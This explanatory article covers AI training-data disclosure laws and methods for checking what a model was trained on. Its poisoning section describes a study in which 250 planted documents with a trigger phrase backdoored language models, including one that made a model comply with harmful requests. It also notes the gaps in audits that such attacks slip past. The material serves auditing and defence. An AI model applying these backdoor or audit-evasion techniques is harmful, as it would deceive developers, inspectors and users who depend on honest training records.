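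Under the template, developers should say which websites they crawled, but no summary listed them. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the version they used. New versions come out regularly, so an outsider cannot tell which pages a model was trained on. Website owners need a crawler's name to block it, but some developers, including Mistral, did not name their own crawlers. The AI Accountability Lab also objected to vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. The grades reflect the researchers' own reading of the law, and the AI Office could accept summaries that the researchers consider inadequate.

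### What California requires

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), developers of generative AI must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning, and any use of synthetic data. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the datasets and whether the datasets contain personal information or material protected by copyright. The law applies to systems released since 2022.

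An illustrator might learn from a summary that a company used images from a particular source between certain dates, but not whether it used her drawings, because the law does not require a searchable list of works. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of the bill required "a description" of the datasets, and that legislators weakened this requirement after objections about trade secrets.

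OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published descriptions of their training data. OpenAI's is short and lists broad categories, such as public data, data from partners and information from users. In an equally brief statement covering all its generative AI services, Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquires and processes data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their disclosures on those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

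Elon Musk's company xAI also published a summary, but sued to block the law. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that even a partial list of sources would help rivals decide what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. A judge refused to suspend the law on March 4, and an appeals court heard the case on November 18 but had not published a decision by November 28. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj points out that xAI's arguments could also be used against other transparency laws.

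AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, and the state law that officials would probably use to enforce it caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues observe that a developer who admits to using copyrighted or personal data risks a far more expensive lawsuit. Disclosing as little as possible may therefore be the cheapest choice for some companies.

### Checking a disclosure from outside

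Transparency advocates often compare these summaries to nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues find the comparison less encouraging, because when the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, 48% listed wrong amounts of vitamins A and C. The agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random testing.

Many claims about training data can't be checked by testing the finished model, because what they describe leaves no trace in it. A can of soup is easier to check, since a laboratory can measure its vitamins. The table draws on Shen and colleagues' analysis of what outsiders can verify.

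| Statement by the developer | Test on the finished model | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| We used no personal information | Getting the model to reveal some can disprove it, but failing to do so proves little | The training data |
| We had licences for everything | None | Contracts, and complaints from owners |
| People consented to our use of their data | None | Consent records |
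| We removed exam questions used for evaluation | Suspiciously good results on those questions are a warning | The training data and the filtering code |
| We did not train on a rival's output | Possible if the rival watermarked its output | The training data |

Access to the data would help with most of these statements, but the auditor then has to search billions of documents or images.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

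LAION-5B is a public dataset that developers used to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. It lists the web addresses and captions of more than five billion images. The list is a fairly good provenance record, since anyone can see where each image came from. But an address and a caption do not reliably reveal what is in a picture.

In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked the dataset for images of child sexual abuse. Even possessing such images is a crime, so instead of looking through the pictures, he used services that check them against hashes of illegal images investigators have already identified. These services also use fingerprints that can match resized copies, which an exact hash would miss.

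Thiel found 3,226 entries that he suspected led to illegal images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the German non-profit that built the dataset, withdrew it and released a cleaned version the following year.

A match with a known image provides strong evidence without anyone having to look at the picture. Thiel's count is still a minimum, because the method cannot find images missing from the database and many of the links in LAION-5B no longer worked by the time of the check.

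Images in a dataset that is only a list of web addresses can also change after the dataset's makers have checked them, because someone who takes over an abandoned website can replace its pictures. If the makers record a hash of each image when they collect it, anyone who downloads the image later can detect the change.

### Poisoned documents

Databases of known images do not help against an attacker who writes new material. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to give a language model a backdoor. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. If the attack worked,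 the model wrote gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The poisoned text made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. These results suggest that poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to hide the same number of documents. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make poisoning harder as datasets grow.

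A model that writes gibberish is a nuisance, but the researchers found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data in subtler attacks. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would answer harmful requests it normally refused.

Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, so the effect of an attack early in training may fade. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and 250 documents may not be enough to backdoor those.

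Even so, the result is bad news for an auditor who plans to read a random sample. Suppose that 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned and the auditor reads 10,000. The expected number of poisoned documents in the sample is

10,000 × 250 / 100,000,000 = 0.025

The chance of seeing even one poisoned document is therefore about 2.5%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read about 1.2 million documents, and would still have to recognise a poisoned one. By contrast, if 66% of licences are wrong, a random sample of ten will almost certainly include a mistake. Sampling works well for finding common faults, but it can't rule out a rare, planted one.

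Software can scan every document instead of a sample. It would probably find pages of gibberish, but it could miss an attack written in fluent prose. Once someone has found a poisoned document, the auditor can use lineage to look up its source and examine everything else from the same place. Some sources, such as web pages that anyone can edit, deserve more suspicion from the start.

Even thorough filtering of synthetic data may not be enough, since researchers have found that text written by one model can influence another in hidden ways after the visible signs are gone.

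### Testing whether a model has seen a text

An illustrator or author without access to the training data can only test the finished model. *Membership inference* means trying to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. For text, the usual clue is low surprisal, because training on a text tends to raise the probability the model assigns to its words.

The obvious test for whether a text was in the training data, seeing whether the model can recite it, can give both false negatives and false positives. Shen and colleagues explain that a model may have memorised a passage without ever producing it. They also cite research by Liu and colleagues in which models reproduced passages that were not in their training data, piecing them together from fragments.

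Surprisal is a more sensitive measure, but a single document's surprisal rarely shows whether the model trained on it. A form letter is predictable even if the model has never seen it, while an experimental poem may remain surprising after training. These differences are usually much larger than the effect of training on a document once among billions. The effect also fades. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) found that a model's memory of a text was strongest just after training on it and then gradually weakened.

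Suppose that training on a document lowers its surprisal by a tenth of the standard deviation between documents, and that the scores follow a bell curve. A test that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents will catch only about 1.3% of those the model trained on. The likelihood ratio of a flag is about 1.3, so a flag is almost worthless as evidence that the model trained on the document.

A newspaper with thousands of articles is in a better position. It can compare the average surprisal of its published articles with that of similar articles it never published. If there are n articles in each group and training lowers surprisal by d standard deviations, the expected gap between the two averages, measured in standard errors, is

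z = d × √(n/2)

When d = 0.1, z is 0.5 with 50 articles in each group and 5 with 5,000, and chance would almost never produce a z that large. Extra samples help detectors of AI text in the same way.

This approach is called *dataset inference*. Maini and colleagues proposed it for language models in 2024. They combined several membership tests and tried them on models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Their method distinguished the parts used for training from parts held back, with no false positives. But they accepted a 10% chance of a false positive in each test, which is too high for a serious accusation.

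The main difficulty is finding a fair comparison group. If the unpublished articles are newer than the published ones, the model may assign them lower probabilities because they mention recent events. Drafts may also be rougher than finished articles. Either difference could produce a large z even if the model was never trained on the newspaper. Other websites may also have quoted the articles, so the test cannot show where the developer got the text. The tester also needs the model's word probabilities, which many companies do not provide.

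### Marks planted in training data

An owner who plans ahead can avoid needing a comparison group by planting a *canary*, a unique piece of text that serves no other purpose. Suppose the newspaper generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random to hide in its web pages, and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the newspaper measures the surprisal of all 1,000 strings. If the model never saw the pages, the planted string has a one in 1,000 chance of having the lowest surprisal.

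Canaries and similar marks can give very good evidence that a model was trained on a particular string, but the developer may have got the string from another site that copied the page. Shen and colleagues call such marks "indisputable" evidence that a developer used the data, which is too strong. A developer can also remove strange strings before training, or train the model further until it no longer retains them. Shen and colleagues list resistance to removal as an open problem.

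A *data watermark* is a faint statistical pattern spread through the data, so it is harder to filter out than a single odd string. It can also reveal that a company trained its model on a rival's answers. If the rival's model favours the words on a secret green list, a model that learns from enough of its output may come to favour them too. The rival could then use its key to the list to test the new model's writing for the same preference. But people post a lot of AI text online, so a weak trace could come from ordinary web pages and would not prove that the company collected the answers deliberately.

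### Tracing an answer to its sources

If the developer publishes the training data, anyone can search it directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that finds passages in the institute's training data that match a model's answer word for word. The tool searches trillions of tokens within seconds.

The search is fast because it uses a *suffix array*, an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the index, narrows the search to the half that would contain the phrase, and repeats. Each step halves the remaining positions, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. The tool finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear in the data, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks those documents by how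 closely they resemble the answer.

When training data can be searched, a reader who doubts an answer can check whether the same words appear in an encyclopedia or a joke. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model relied on that document. Thousands of pages may contain the same phrase, and the model might have written it without any of them.

OLMoTrace also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that also appear in many unrelated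 programs.

Nobody outside the company can use such a tool on a model whose training data is secret. The company could offer a search box that shows only whether a given work is in the data, which would answer the illustrator's question. Shen and colleagues found no law that requires companies to offer one. Even if one were available, the illustrator would have to trust the company's answer unless an inspector could compare it with the actual data.

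### Proving what a model was trained on

An inspector who receives a dataset from a developer needs to know whether the developer trained the model on it. The most direct check would be to repeat the whole training run and compare the results. Choi and colleagues rule this out because a government that did it routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Small differences in hardware behaviour would also stop the final weights from matching exactly.

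"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" proposes a *proof of training data* that takes less computation to check than retraining the model. The developer gives the inspector a transcript containing the data, the training code and a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved at regular points during training. The inspector then tests whether the data could have produced the checkpoints.

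One test uses the fading memory described above. For each document, the inspector calculates

memorisation = average surprisal of unseen documents − surprisal of this document

If the training transcript is accurate, the model's memorisation of a document jumps at the first checkpoint after it trained on that document. If the developer invented the checkpoints or skipped much of the data, the jump is missing or smaller. The inspector needs to test only about 1% of the documents.

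A determined cheat might instead look for harmless data that would lead to the same weights, for example by crafting documents that push the model in a chosen direction. To prevent this, the developer has to derive the starting weights and the order of the documents from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and r is a short random number chosen by the developer. Changing one character in any document changes the seed and therefore the entire order, so someone trying to cheat cannot tailor documents to a particular moment in training without changing when the model trains on them.

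The researchers tested the method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and parts of it on larger models with up to a billion. The method detected transcripts that joined two separate training runs and transcripts with invented intermediate checkpoints. It also detected when a developer had left out even a small part of the data they claimed to have used. These tests added about 1.3% to the compute used for training. The inspector may also have to rerun suspicious segments of the training run. The experiment had 18 segments, so each rerun would add about 5.6% to the training compute.

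Secret additions are the hardest to catch, because the inspector cannot test the model's memory of documents nobody has disclosed. A large addition changes the weights more than expected, and the inspector can confirm the problem by repeating that stretch of training. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was 5% of one stretch, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments totaled about 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times fewer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect a planted backdoor or a few copyrighted books, which are among the things an inspector would most want to find.

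The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because that data does not exist when training begins and so cannot determine the seed. Developers now train their reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so a proof could cover only the earlier part of such a model's training.

The inspector needs hardware similar to the developer's and access to the developer's data, code and weights, which few companies would hand over. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Shen and colleagues mention protected hardware that could attest which data entered a training run, and cryptographic proofs that every step used only data the developer had committed to in advance. In 2023, Choi and colleagues considered such proofs far too slow for large models. Even a fast version would rely on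 exact hashes, so if a developer trained on a pirated novel with a few words changed on each page, a search for the hash of the publisher's text would find nothing.
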